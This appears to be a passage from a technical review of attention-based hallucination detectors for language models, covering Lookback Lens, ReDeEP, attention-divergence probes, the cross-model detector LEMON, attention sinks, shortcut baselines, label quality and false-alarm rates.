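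Suppose a layer has two heads and the passage has three tokens. Head A gives these tokens weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, head B gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and each gives its remaining 0.4 to other text. Both heads have a sum of 0.6 and, counting the remaining 0.4 as an extra entry, an entropy of 1.72. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, and each has a JS-Div of 0.16. If head B had the same weights as head A, the sum and entropy would stay the same, but the similarity would rise to 1 and the JS-Div fall to 0. Matys and colleagues expected heads to become more alike when a model writes something unreliable. In most of their datasets and models, the average JS-Div was higher for supported text, as they expected, and so was the average sum.

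The sum tends to fall as an answer gets longer, while the lookback ratio tends to rise. If the passage makes up 800 of a prompt's 1,000 tokens, a head with uniform attention puts 0.80 of its weight on the passage at the start of the answer and 0.67 after 200 tokens. Matys and colleagues therefore propose giving the classifier the passage's current share of all tokens as an additional input. This lets the classifier correct for length, but it also reveals the position in the answer, which the classifier could use as a shortcut, as it could with a drifting lookback ratio.

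Matys and colleagues also describe each token by the attention weights from the following step, when the model processes it, because all candidate tokens share the same weights at the step where the model chooses between them. They don't report a comparison with the usual alignment, and in a window of eight tokens the shift replaces only one of the eight sets of weights.

In the experiments, GPT-4o labelled the answers. On 75 samples, its labels and a human expert's had a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A logistic regression scored windows of eight tokens. One detector was trained on answers to Natural Questions and the other on CNN/DailyMail summaries. The test sets included HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The table lists AUROCs for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

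| Training data | Test data | Lookback Lens, retrained | Passage sum, all heads | Passage sum, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Natural Questions | XSum | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Natural Questions | CNN/DailyMail | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| CNN/DailyMail | XSum | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| CNN/DailyMail | HotpotQA | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Natural Questions | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

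The largest differences are in the last two rows. When trained on summaries and tested on questions, Lookback Lens was close to chance, although Chuang and colleagues reported 0.66 for this kind of transfer. Matys and colleagues used the original training script with their own prompt, so the drop is consistent with their objection. But they didn't test Lookback Lens on the passage tokens alone, so the improvement could also come from using a sum instead of a ratio, shifting by one token or adding length as an input.

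The column for selected heads is somewhat too favourable, because Matys and colleagues picked the selection method that did best on these same test sets. In the column for all heads, which involves no such choice, the passage sum still performs clearly better in the last two rows. With training on Natural Questions, however, it performs worse than Lookback Lens on two of three test sets.

JS-Div did best overall on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, while the sum did best on Gemma-2-9B. Results also varied greatly between models. When detectors were trained on summaries and tested on Natural Questions using all heads, the AUROC was 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.57 for Gemma-2-9B. Matys and colleagues recommend the sum as a default because it is the fastest to compute and was the most stable across models. It is also easy to interpret, and a developer who already records each head's share of attention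 to the context only has to restrict that measurement to the passage.

### Keeping some heads and dropping others

Chuang and colleagues got their best results with all 1,024 heads, but they compared this only with subsets of up to 100 heads, and only on marked spans. Matys and colleagues tested larger subsets on windows. One of their selection methods adds a column of random numbers to the inputs, fits a logistic regression, and keeps the heads whose coefficients are larger in absolute value than the random column's. They repeat this three times and keep only the heads that pass every time. For Llama-2 trained on questions, this kept 48% of the heads and raised the AUROC on XSum from 0.58 to 0.67, with little change on the other two test sets.

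They suggest first trying a simpler method, which ranks heads by their Spearman correlation with the labels and keeps a chosen share of those with a p-value below 0.001. That threshold excluded only about 4% of heads for Llama-2 trained on summaries. One likely reason is that the windows overlap, so the significance test treats near-copies as independent evidence and even weak correlations pass. The share of heads to keep therefore matters much more than the threshold.

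The best results usually required about half the heads or more, but much smaller sets sometimes did nearly as well. For Llama-3.1 trained on questions, an L1 penalty that kept 19% of the heads gave AUROCs of 0.86, 0.69 and 0.71 on the three test sets, compared with 0.84, 0.69 and 0.72 for all heads. Selecting heads can therefore reduce how much a program has to record, with little loss in AUROC. To find out whether selection also improves transfer, a developer needs validation data from a second task, kept separate from the final test.

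### Copying heads and the push from stored knowledge

Choosing heads by coefficient or correlation doesn't reveal what they do. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) connected the errors to copying heads, a known type of head that moves information about a token in a way that makes the model more likely to write that token again. Researchers identify copying heads from the matrix $W_V W_O$, which turns a source token's vector into the head's contribution. If the matrix's eigenvalues are mostly positive, the contribution tends to point in the same direction as the source vector.

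Sun and colleagues studied answers based on retrieved documents that were accurate and relevant. When such an answer is still wrong, the model may have used too little of the documents or too much of what it learned in training. They measure each possibility with a separate score:

$$\mathcal{E}_n^{\ell,h} = \frac{e \cdot x_n^{L}}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert x_n^{L}\rVert}, \qquad \mathcal{P}_n^{\ell} = JS\left(q(x_n^{\text{mid},\ell}),\, q(x_n^{\ell})\right)$$

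The external context score $\mathcal{E}$ for a head is the cosine similarity between the current token's final-layer hidden state $x_n^L$ and a vector $e$. The vector $e$ is the average of the final-layer hidden states of the 10% of context tokens to which the head gives the most weight. The attention weights only decide which tokens enter the average, so a head that gives the context almost no attention can still get a high score.

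The parametric knowledge score $\mathcal{P}$ measures how much a layer's MLP changes the model's prediction. The program uses a function $q$ to convert the residual stream just before the MLP ($x_n^{\text{mid},\ell}$) and just after it ($x_n^{\ell}$) into next-token probabilities, then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. The program averages both scores over all tokens of the answer.

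For example, suppose that before the MLP the model gives 1963 a probability of 0.6 and 1965 a probability of 0.2, and that the MLP swaps them. The divergence is about 0.10. If the MLP instead corrected the prediction from 1965 to 1963, the divergence would be the same. The score measures how much the MLP changes the prediction, but not whether the change is a mistake or whether it comes from stored knowledge. The MLP could instead be processing information that attention has just brought in from the document.

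Sun and colleagues tested both scores on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the RAGTruth training set. The context score was higher on average for truthful answers in 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. Heads with a larger difference also tended to be copying heads (correlation 0.41). The knowledge score was higher for hallucinated answers, mainly in the later layers.

A difference in 98% of heads seems too uniform to come from the copying heads. Every head's context score uses the same vector $x_n^L$ for the current token, so if an invented word is less similar in meaning to the document than a supported one, the score will drop for nearly all heads, wherever they attend. The score can still be useful for detection, but it then works partly by comparing the answer with the document.

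In a further analysis, Sun and colleagues attribute most of the hallucinations to the model losing information after copying heads have attended to it, and fewer to heads failing to attend to the document. This would be a serious limitation for Lookback Lens and AggTruth, which use only attention weights. If heads attend to the right sentence and the model then fails to use it, the weights may look normal.

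Sun and colleagues tested for causation by adding noise to the attention scores of copying heads and, separately, amplifying the later MLPs that correlated with hallucination. Both changes affected the probability of truthful answers significantly more than the same changes to other heads or MLPs. The researchers conclude that these components have a causal role in hallucination. The experiment shows that truthful answers depend on them, but not that the components malfunction in the same way when an unaltered model makes an error.

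Their detector, ReDeEP, combines the two scores, and they report that it significantly outperforms earlier detectors on the RAGTruth and Dolly (AC) datasets. Someone who already has a lookback classifier could test the idea easily by adding the knowledge scores, only one per layer, to its inputs. Any improvement would show that the MLPs provide information that the attention weights lack.

### How concentrated the attention is

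The measures so far require a supplied text, and SAT Probe requires someone to mark the constraint tokens. A detector published in May 2026, in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, needs neither. It measures how far each head's attention is from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, U) = \sum_{x=1}^{T} P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{1/T} = \log T - H(P)$$

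$P$ holds the head's weights over the $T$ tokens available at a step, $U$ gives each token a weight of $1/T$, and $H(P)$ is the entropy of the head's weights. If a head gives four tokens weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.45. It would be 0 if the weights were equal and 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) if all the weight were on one token. For each head, the detector averages the divergence over the tokens of the answer, and a logistic regression with an L1 penalty combines the heads' averages.

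The maximum possible value is $\log T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens available, so it grows with the length of the text. A head that always attends to a single token scores 4.6 with 100 tokens available and 5.3 with 200. The paper checked whether simple properties such as the length of the prompt or the answer could explain the results on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. Each property alone predicted correctness poorly.

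| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions, multiple choice) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

These AUROCs are high given that nobody had to mark any tokens. The TruthfulQA results are the least certain, because they come from only 216 samples. Each score comes from training and testing on the same dataset, so the scores don't show how well a detector would do on a new kind of question. Calibration was good on GSM8K, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy) of 0.04 to 0.06.

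For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, the paper also reports an AUROC of 0.87 when the divergence is computed over the answer tokens and 0.77 when it is computed over the prompt tokens alone. The prompt-only version can be used to predict errors before the model writes anything, because it needs only the prompt's attention weights.

The paper suggests that diffuse attention reflects a lack of knowledge, but also that a hallucinating model may concentrate on misleading tokens, so it doesn't settle what concentrated attention means. On TriviaQA, wrong answers had more very high divergence values than correct answers did. However, using each head's maximum instead of its average lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.80, so these extreme values aren't enough by themselves. A developer can't simply treat concentrated attention as a sign of a correct answer or of a wrong one, and needs labelled answers to train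 the regression.

The comparison with other detectors is weaker evidence. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the paper lists 0.78 for attention divergence, 0.71 for TOHA (which analyses the attention weights as a graph), 0.70 for a method that compares several sampled answers, and 0.49 for ReDeEP. All the figures except the paper's own come from an earlier study. Some of these methods use no labelled answers, whereas the divergence probe was trained on labels from the same dataset. ReDeEP does no better than chance here, although Sun and colleagues report that it succeeds on RAGTruth, so it needs to be tested on new data before being adopted.

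### Weights or contributions

Attention weights don't measure how much information a head moves from each token. Earlier research on machine translation measured contributions instead. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2021) estimates how much the source sentence contributes to each word of a translation, compared with the words already translated. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale and colleagues, 2022) uses a low source contribution as a sign that a translation has become detached from its source. A developer could do something roughly equivalent in a language model by replacing each weight in the lookback ratio with the norm of the corresponding attention contribution. This would reduce the influence of tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little,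 as attention sinks can. Contributions brought little overall benefit when Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried them on closed-book questions, so they are worth the extra computation only if a test on the developer's own data shows a gain.

### Fitting one model's heads to another's

To reuse their 7B detector on the 13B version of Llama-2-Chat, which has 1,600 heads instead of 1,024, Chuang and colleagues had the 7B model write answers and then ran the 13B model on the same text, so that both models produced lookback ratios for identical words. With linear regression, they predicted each 7B ratio from all 1,600 of the 13B ratios:

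$$v_{7B} \approx M v_{13B} + c$$

The matrix $M$ has 1,024 rows and 1,600 columns, and $c$ is a list of constants. To score a new answer, the program records the 13B model's ratios, converts them with this formula, and passes the result to the 7B detector without retraining it.

| Training → test | Marked spans: trained on 13B | Marked spans: mapped from 7B | Windows: trained on 13B | Windows: mapped from 7B |
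|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → new questions | 0.933 | 0.806 | 0.637 | 0.624 |
| Questions → summaries | 0.840 | 0.735 | 0.604 | 0.588 |
| Summaries → questions | 0.843 | 0.782 | 0.608 | 0.605 |

The mapping lowered the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.13 on marked spans. It barely lowered it on windows, but the detectors trained directly on the 13B model were already weak there.

The first row also supports the suspicion that overlapping windows inflated the 7B detector's score of 0.87 on questions. In that row, the training questions came from a separate set, and the detector scored only 0.64 on windows, although its score on marked spans stayed high. The change of model may explain some of the drop.

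Guided decoding with the mapped detector raised the share of the 13B model's XSum summaries that were correct by 3.2 percentage points, from 52.9% with ordinary decoding. The detector brought no significant improvement when it was moved to a new model and, at the same time, from CNN/DailyMail summaries to a new task, Natural Questions.

A developer can replace the 1,024 regressions in this procedure with one. The mapping and the total inside the 7B detector's logistic regression are both linear, so combining them gives one coefficient for each 13B head. Least squares gives the same coefficients if the developer predicts the 7B detector's total directly from the 13B ratios.

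In many cases the mapping is unnecessary. Whether a source supports a sentence doesn't depend on which model processes it, so the labels for the 7B model's answers are still valid when the 13B model processes the same text. A developer who has to run both models on this text anyway can train a new detector on the 13B ratios and the existing labels. The mapping is useful when the developer has the trained detector but not its labelled data. With a forecasting method such as SAT Probe, the developer can't simply reuse the old labels, because a different model will answer different questions correctly.

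### A detector that ignores the order of heads

In October 2026, Bar-Shalom and colleagues presented LEMON, a detector designed to work on a new model without labels from that model or a fitted mapping. They found a correlation of 0.04 between same-numbered heads in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B for a single token. Across 104 tokens that both models had hallucinated, the correlation averaged 0.07 and was at most 0.19.

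Head numbers are arbitrary because swapping two heads in a layer, along with their parts of the output matrix, doesn't change the function the model computes. The attention divergence probes selected no head with the same layer and number in all three models, which is uninformative because heads with the same role could have different numbers in each model.

Before turning to LEMON, Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried to match heads by their behaviour. They paired layers by relative depth, so that layer 16 of 32 corresponds to layer 20 of 40. Within each pair of layers, they computed every head's average lookback ratio and used the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing of heads with the smallest total difference. If two heads in the old model average 0.20 and 0.70 and two in the new model average 0.65 and 0.25, the algorithm pairs 0.20 with 0.25 and 0.70 with 0.65, for a total difference of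 0.10. The method needs no labels from the new model and computes the new model's averages from the single answer under test. But two heads can have similar averages for different reasons, and an average over one short answer is noisy.

LEMON does not match heads. It represents an answer as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and processes it with a neural network in five steps.

1. Merge the whole prompt into one node, and make each window of eight answer tokens another node.
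2. Connect each window to the prompt and to earlier windows. Each connection carries a table of attention weights with a cell for every head in every layer. Discard weights below 0.1.
3. Update each node with information from the nodes it attends to. In the version that did best, the same small network processes every cell of the table separately.
4. Pass information along the sequence of windows with a small transformer, again separately for each cell.
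5. Average the results over all cells and convert the average into a score for each window.

LEMON applies the same calculation to every cell before averaging, so shuffling the heads doesn't change the score, and the number of heads can differ between models. It can still respond to specialised heads, because its network receives each head's pattern of attention over the answer so far and can learn to respond strongly to a certain pattern wherever it occurs. The network also receives the probability the model gave to each token it wrote, so LEMON doesn't rely on attention alone.

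Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each had been the test model. The data came from RAGTruth's three tasks: summarizing, answering questions, and describing businesses from structured records. The table gives the average AUROC over the three tasks.

| Test model | Token probability | Lookback ratio | Lookback ratio, matched heads | LEMON |
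|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.578 | 0.488 | 0.613 | 0.749 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.523 | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.676 | 0.495 | 0.575 | 0.685 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.583 | 0.524 | 0.606 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.616 | 0.543 | 0.501 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.611 | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.663 |
| Average | 0.598 | 0.515 | 0.571 | 0.694 |

A lookback detector trained on other models was nearly useless on a new one when the attention heads weren't matched. Matching them raised the average AUROC to 0.571, still below the 0.598 of token probability, which needs no training. LEMON did clearly better than these, though its AUROC of 0.69 is modest for a detector meant to work without further adjustment. Bar-Shalom and colleagues didn't compare LEMON with the linear mapping of Chuang and colleagues, which had lost little performance on windows when transferring a detector between two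 closely related models.

LEMON's average fell to 0.656 without token probabilities and to 0.645 without the attention graph, so each adds something to the other. A version that treated heads as a fixed, ordered list scored only 0.587, which is good evidence that ignoring head order makes the transfer possible.

Labelling errors may have lowered some of the scores. People labelled the answers of the two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, while another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, labelled those of the other three. Bar-Shalom and colleagues audited 90 of the machine-labelled answers and found that Qwen2.5-32B sometimes flagged statements that the source supported, especially in answers to questions. On question answering, LEMON's AUROC averaged 0.83 for the three models with human labels and 0.69 for the others. Differences between the models may account for part of this gap.

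A further test used ten models that LEMON had never trained on. These models answered general questions without any supplied text, so their mistakes were closed-book errors, whereas LEMON had been trained on contextual hallucinations. LEMON averaged 0.677, compared with 0.538 for token probability, the only other method in this test. It is encouraging that LEMON worked about as well on closed-book errors as on contextual ones. However, each model contributed only 53 to 100 answers, and for Phi-4-mini LEMON scored 0.551, below token probability at 0.597. The 16 models date from 2023 to 2025 and have at most 13 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the method works on larger or more recent ones.

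Because LEMON scores each window as soon as the model writes it, a program can stop an answer before the user sees a doubtful passage. When Llama-2-13B answered questions, a threshold that let through 90% of the text reduced the share of hallucinated content by more than 43%, and 73% of the answers reached the user complete. Many of the others would have stopped partway through, which might be acceptable for a long summary but not for a short factual answer.

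LEMON adds little time to generation. On one RAGTruth question with Llama-2-13B, it increased the time per token by about 6%, or 2.6 milliseconds. The detector's network took 0.3 milliseconds of this, and updating the graph and collecting the attention weights took the rest.

LEMON is most useful when a developer has no labels for the new model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also trained a version that a developer can adapt with a few labelled answers, and compared it with an ordinary lookback classifier trained on the same answers. With ten labelled answers, the adapted LEMON scored 0.022 higher, and with more, the two performed about equally. Since labelling with GPT-4o is cheap, for a single model it is probably simpler to label some of its answers and train a lookback classifier on them. LEMON makes more sense for an operator who changes models often or has to monitor a new one from its first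 day.

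## Checking that a detector measures what it claims to

A detector can get a high AUROC for the wrong reason. Its classifier may have learned to recognise long answers or famous people, or the attention weights it uses may have little to do with the supplied text. A developer can't identify these faults from the AUROC alone, but can check for signs of most of them in data already collected for training.

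### Weight parked on the first token

An attention head's weights must add up to 1, even when no token matches its query well. In many language models, the surplus attention goes to the first few tokens, whatever they are. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) call these tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They found that every head above the bottom two layers of Llama-2-7B attends heavily to the first token. They suggest that early tokens become sinks because nearly all later tokens can attend to them.

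"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tests whether the content of a text's first tokens matters. When Llama-2-13B processed a book while keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters far more than their meaning.

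Weight on a sink is therefore poor evidence that a head is using the supplied text, but Lookback Lens counts the first token of the prompt as context. Suppose a head gives 0.70 of its weight to the first token, 0.20 to the rest of a 1,000-token prompt, and 0.10 to 100 generated tokens. If these shares change to 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, the lookback ratio stays at 0.47, although attention to the rest of the prompt has fallen by three quarters. With the first token left out, the ratio falls from 0.17 to 0.05.

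SAT Probe may have a similar problem when a name opens the prompt, as in "Mahmoud Fawzi has a citizenship from", one of the citizenship prompts that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used. In Llama-2, several initial tokens act as attention sinks, so some of the attention on "Mahmoud" may be due to its position. This matters because citizenship was the clearest case where attention predicted errors better than confidence did. To check, a developer can put the same neutral sentence before every prompt and retrain the probe. If its AUROC drops a lot, some of the signal probably came from the name's position.

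Sinks can also be informative. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* builds a detector, SinkProbe, from them. For each head, SinkProbe computes the average weight that each token receives from later tokens, and passes the few highest values to a logistic regression. The top sink was almost always in the prompt, while lower-ranked ones were more often in the answer, especially for maths problems. It is therefore better to keep the weight on the first token as a separate input than to discard it, and to compare the detector's AUROC with and without that input. If most of the AUROC comes from the sink, the detector may still be useful, but it isn't measuring attention to the source.

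In some attention designs, a head's weights don't have to add up to 1. Xiao and colleagues tested a softmax that adds 1 to the denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than 1, although the model still needed other early tokens as sinks. In a model with that design, a program can't calculate the lookback ratio from the context's share of attention alone. Summing a few heads' weights over all tokens is a quick way to check whether they add up to 1.

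### Weight is not influence

A token's attention contribution depends on both its weight and the length of its transformed vector, which are multiplied together. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.2 contributes 0.12, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 3 contributes 0.30. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) looked for such mismatches in BERT, an older transformer that analyses text instead of generating it. Attention heads gave large weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, but it contributed little. Its vector tended to be shorter where its weight was larger (Spearman correlation −0.69). For tokens other than special markers, commas and full stops, the correlation was only −0.06.

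They also found that common words had shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its attention weight. If current models behave similarly, the same weight adds a longer vector for a rare surname than for "the", and a detector that sums weights over a passage misses this difference. A developer can compute the score once from weights and once from contributions, then look at the answers that the two scores rank very differently. If punctuation or special markers account for the difference, the weights overstate how much the model took from the text.

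A large contribution doesn't prove influence on the answer either, because later layers can leave it unused or cancel it out. Measuring influence requires an intervention, such as blocking attention to a token and checking whether the answer changes.

Before today's language models existed, researchers were already disputing whether attention explains a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied classifiers that combined an LSTM, an older network that reads a text word by word, with one attention layer. They argued that if attention explained the output, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance. The average rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure was about 0.37 for film reviews and around 0.1 for newsgroup posts. They also searched for different attention weights that would leave the output unchanged.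 In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" gave essentially the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each text, rather than taking them from a trained model. They also argued that attention can provide one explanation without being the only possible one. In one test, they gave fixed weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its neighbours. For predicting diabetes from hospital discharge notes, the classifier's F1 was 0.75 with the LSTM's weights, 0.40 with equal weights, and 0.50 with adversarial weights, which came from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. On a similar task about anaemia, however, the adversarial weights did as well as the LSTM's.

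Neither side's results rule out using attention to predict errors, which requires only a reliable correlation. The diabetes result shows that a separate classifier can use information in attention weights. But a low score doesn't justify telling a user that the model got the year wrong because it made too little use of the name. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends input saliency methods for finding influential tokens, since they are designed for that purpose. A correlation without a known cause may disappear when the prompts or the model change, so a developer has to keep testing it.

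### Baselines that see only a shortcut

A developer can test whether a detector relies on a shortcut by training a second classifier on the shortcut alone, using the same labels and data split. If the second classifier scores about as well as the detector, the attention weights may be adding little.

| The baseline sees only | Fault it can expose | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the answer, and the lengths of prompt and answer | The detector infers length from the weights | The detector's AUROC falls sharply among answers of similar length |
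| The entity's page views or site links | The detector measures fame | Its AUROC is near 0.5 within narrow bands of popularity |
| The type of question | The detector recognises types with high error rates | Its AUROC is high overall but low within each type |
| The words of the answer | Wrong answers in the dataset differ in style | The baseline does well without the source text |
| Attention to random words in the question | Marking the entity is unnecessary | The AUROC is the same as with the constraint tokens |

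Detectors are worth checking against answer length even if they don't use it directly, because some attention heads' lookback ratios rise as an answer gets longer. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), simple measures such as the mean and standard deviation of answer length often matched or beat more complex detectors, including one that compares the meanings of several sampled answers.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies the length check by dividing a test set into four equal groups by output length. The share of outputs with the positive label rises from 45% in the shortest group to 70% in the longest, so knowing only the group would give an AUROC of about 0.59. The paper's detector scores between 0.955 and 0.980 within each group, which length can't explain. It scores 0.865 among the longest tenth of outputs, but that estimate is imprecise because it's based on only 31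 outputs.

Question type can inflate an AUROC even more. Suppose a test set has 100 questions about capitals, 90 of them answered correctly, and 100 about birth years, 20 of them answered correctly. A detector that gives every capital question one score and every birth-year question a lower one gets an AUROC of 0.85, although it can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones within either type. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their pooled probe on each dataset separately.

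*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes the same problem in classifiers that rely on a question's subject area. If a model is usually wrong about history but answers questions about Abraham Lincoln correctly, a classifier that has learned only to recognise history questions will wrongly predict errors on the Lincoln questions. The paper proposes a method for estimating the combined effect of such shortcuts without anyone having to identify each one.

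The baseline that sees only the answer's words is most useful for ready-made datasets. According to *PARALLAX* (2026), HaluEval puts correct and hallucinated answers in the same prompt, so a classifier can use differences in wording that have nothing to do with the model's uncertainty. Testing on a second dataset can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to check for. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), published detectors and simple linear probes performed close to chance outside the data they were trained on. These methods used internal signals other than attention, but a classifier trained on attention can also learn a dataset's quirks.

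### Keeping related examples together

Overlapping windows are nearly identical, so all windows from one response, and all responses to one source document, belong on the same side of a train-test split. The passage-sum detector of Matys and colleagues, trained on CNN/DailyMail summaries, had an AUROC of 0.89 in cross-validation but 0.71 on XSum. Differences between the datasets may explain much of the gap, but overlap would also inflate the cross-validation score if windows from one response fell on both sides of a split.

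Overlap between windows also affects estimates of uncertainty. A thousand overlapping windows from 50 responses contain much less independent evidence than a thousand separate answers, so a bootstrap should resample whole responses rather than individual windows.

For closed-book questions, the developer should also keep all questions about the same entity in the same split. If a question about Michael Jordan's birth year is in the training set and one about his birthplace is in the test set, the probe can learn that his name usually goes with correct answers. A large drop in AUROC after regrouping the data this way suggests that the probe had relied on recognising names.

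A careful split between training and test data may still leave some overlap. Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept both wordings of each letter pair on the same side of the split, but "starts with e" occurs in 26 pairs. If the attention weights reveal the letter, a probe could learn from other pairs which letters are easy for the model. Keeping some letters entirely out of the training data would test this.

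### Labels that favour the detector

Exact matching and word-overlap measures can mark correct answers as wrong because of their wording. ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. If the reference is "1963" and the model writes "Michael Jordan was born in Brooklyn in 1963", one of the answer's eight words matches, so precision is 1/8, recall is 1, and the combined F1 score is 0.22. With the usual cut-off of 0.3, this answer counts as an error, while "1963" alone counts as correct. A detector that has learned only to flag long answers will score well on such labels.

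*The Illusion of Progress* compares correctness labels from ROUGE-L with those from GPT-4o-mini. On Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, perplexity as an error detector had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.58 with GPT-4o-mini labels. This is a 31% drop, though the paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. For Llama, some detectors scored higher with GPT-4o-mini labels, so poor labels can also understate a detector's performance.

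For the paper, three people also checked 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two labelling methods disagreed. They considered 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled as errors to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o-mini labelled as errors. GPT-4o-mini is clearly the better judge, but about a quarter of its error labels were still mistaken in this difficult sample.

A judge model's labels also depend on the set-up. Chuang et al. and Matys et al. both used GPT-4o to check Llama-2-7B-Chat. It rated 49.6% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries as correct in the first study and 74.4% in the second. On Natural Questions, it rated 67.8% of answers as correct in the first study and 54.9% in the second. The studies used different prompts and samples, which may account for some of the difference. A developer should have people label a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts,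 then measure their agreement with the judge separately for each error type and answer length.

A classifier can also score well by identifying which model wrote an answer, if one model makes more errors than the others and has a recognisable style. Reporting AUROC separately for each model's answers exposes this, as does leaving one model's answers out of the training data and testing on them. *Grounding Probes* (2026) runs the second test on classifiers that use the hidden states of a model reading the text, and finds that AUROC falls by roughly 0.02. The paper also acknowledges that its training and test labels follow the same annotation rules, so a good test score can't show whether a probe detects unsupported statements or merely learns those rules.

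### How many alarms are right

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A detector flags 70 of the wrong answers and also 180 of the 900 correct ones. It has caught 70% of the errors, but only 70 of its 250 flags, or 28%, are right. Of the 750 answers it doesn't flag, 30 are wrong, which is an error rate of 4%, compared with 10% overall. This may be good enough for sending flagged answers to a stronger model, but warnings that are wrong 72% of the time would annoy users.

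The share of correct flags depends heavily on how often the model is wrong:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Flags per 1,000 answers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 78% |
| 10% | 250 | 28% |
| 1% | 205 | 3% |

The detector catches 70% of errors and falsely flags 20% of correct answers in every row, so its AUROC doesn't change. Published test sets, such as the summaries of Chuang and colleagues, often have error rates close to the one in the first row. An operator whose model is wrong 10% of the time will see far more false alarms than on those test sets. The operator should choose the cut-off on data with a realistic error rate.

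The classifier's probabilities can be misleading for the same reason. Matys and colleagues weighted the two classes equally in training, a common remedy when errors are rare, so the output behaves as if half of the examples were errors. Multiplying the predicted odds by the real odds of an error corrects this. For example, an error probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If 10% of real examples are errors, the corrected odds are 4 × 0.1/0.9, or 0.44, which is a probability of 0.31.

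False alarms also add up over a long answer. If a detector falsely flags 5% of supported windows and its errors are independent, about 64% of fully supported answers with 20 windows will get at least one flag. A developer who plans to block or rewrite whole answers should therefore measure the false alarm rate per answer as well as per window.

### Getting the weights, and what they cost

Fast attention code such as the standard version of FlashAttention doesn't store the attention weights, so a developer needs a slower implementation or a modified version. It is worth checking on a few prompts that the replacement produces the same text as the production code. Small numerical differences can change which token the model chooses, and the detector would then score a different answer.

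With 1,024 heads and a 4,000-token prompt, the model computes about 4.1 million attention weights on the prompt for each generated token. At two bytes each, that is 8.2 megabytes per token, or 1.6 gigabytes for a 200-token answer. If the program instead sums each head's weights on the passage during generation and keeps only the totals, it stores about 2 kilobytes per token.

Some models limit certain layers to a sliding window of recent tokens. Once the text is longer than the window, those layers can't attend to the beginning of the passage. Matys and colleagues restricted their tests to 4,096 tokens for this reason. The missing weights could be mistaken for evidence that the model isn't using its source. A sudden drop in attention to the source in the same layers at the same text length is a sign of this problem, and the developer can exclude tokens outside the window from the average.

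Users of closed models such as GPT-4o can't read those models' attention weights, but they can have an open model read the finished text and use the open model's internal signals instead. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes one such detector, LLM-Check, which uses an auxiliary model's attention, hidden states and output probabilities. *Grounding Probes* uses only the reading model's hidden states, and its classifiers work with only one reading model, layer and numeric precision. Switching to another reading model requires extracting new hidden states, which takes under an hour per model on an Nvidia A100.

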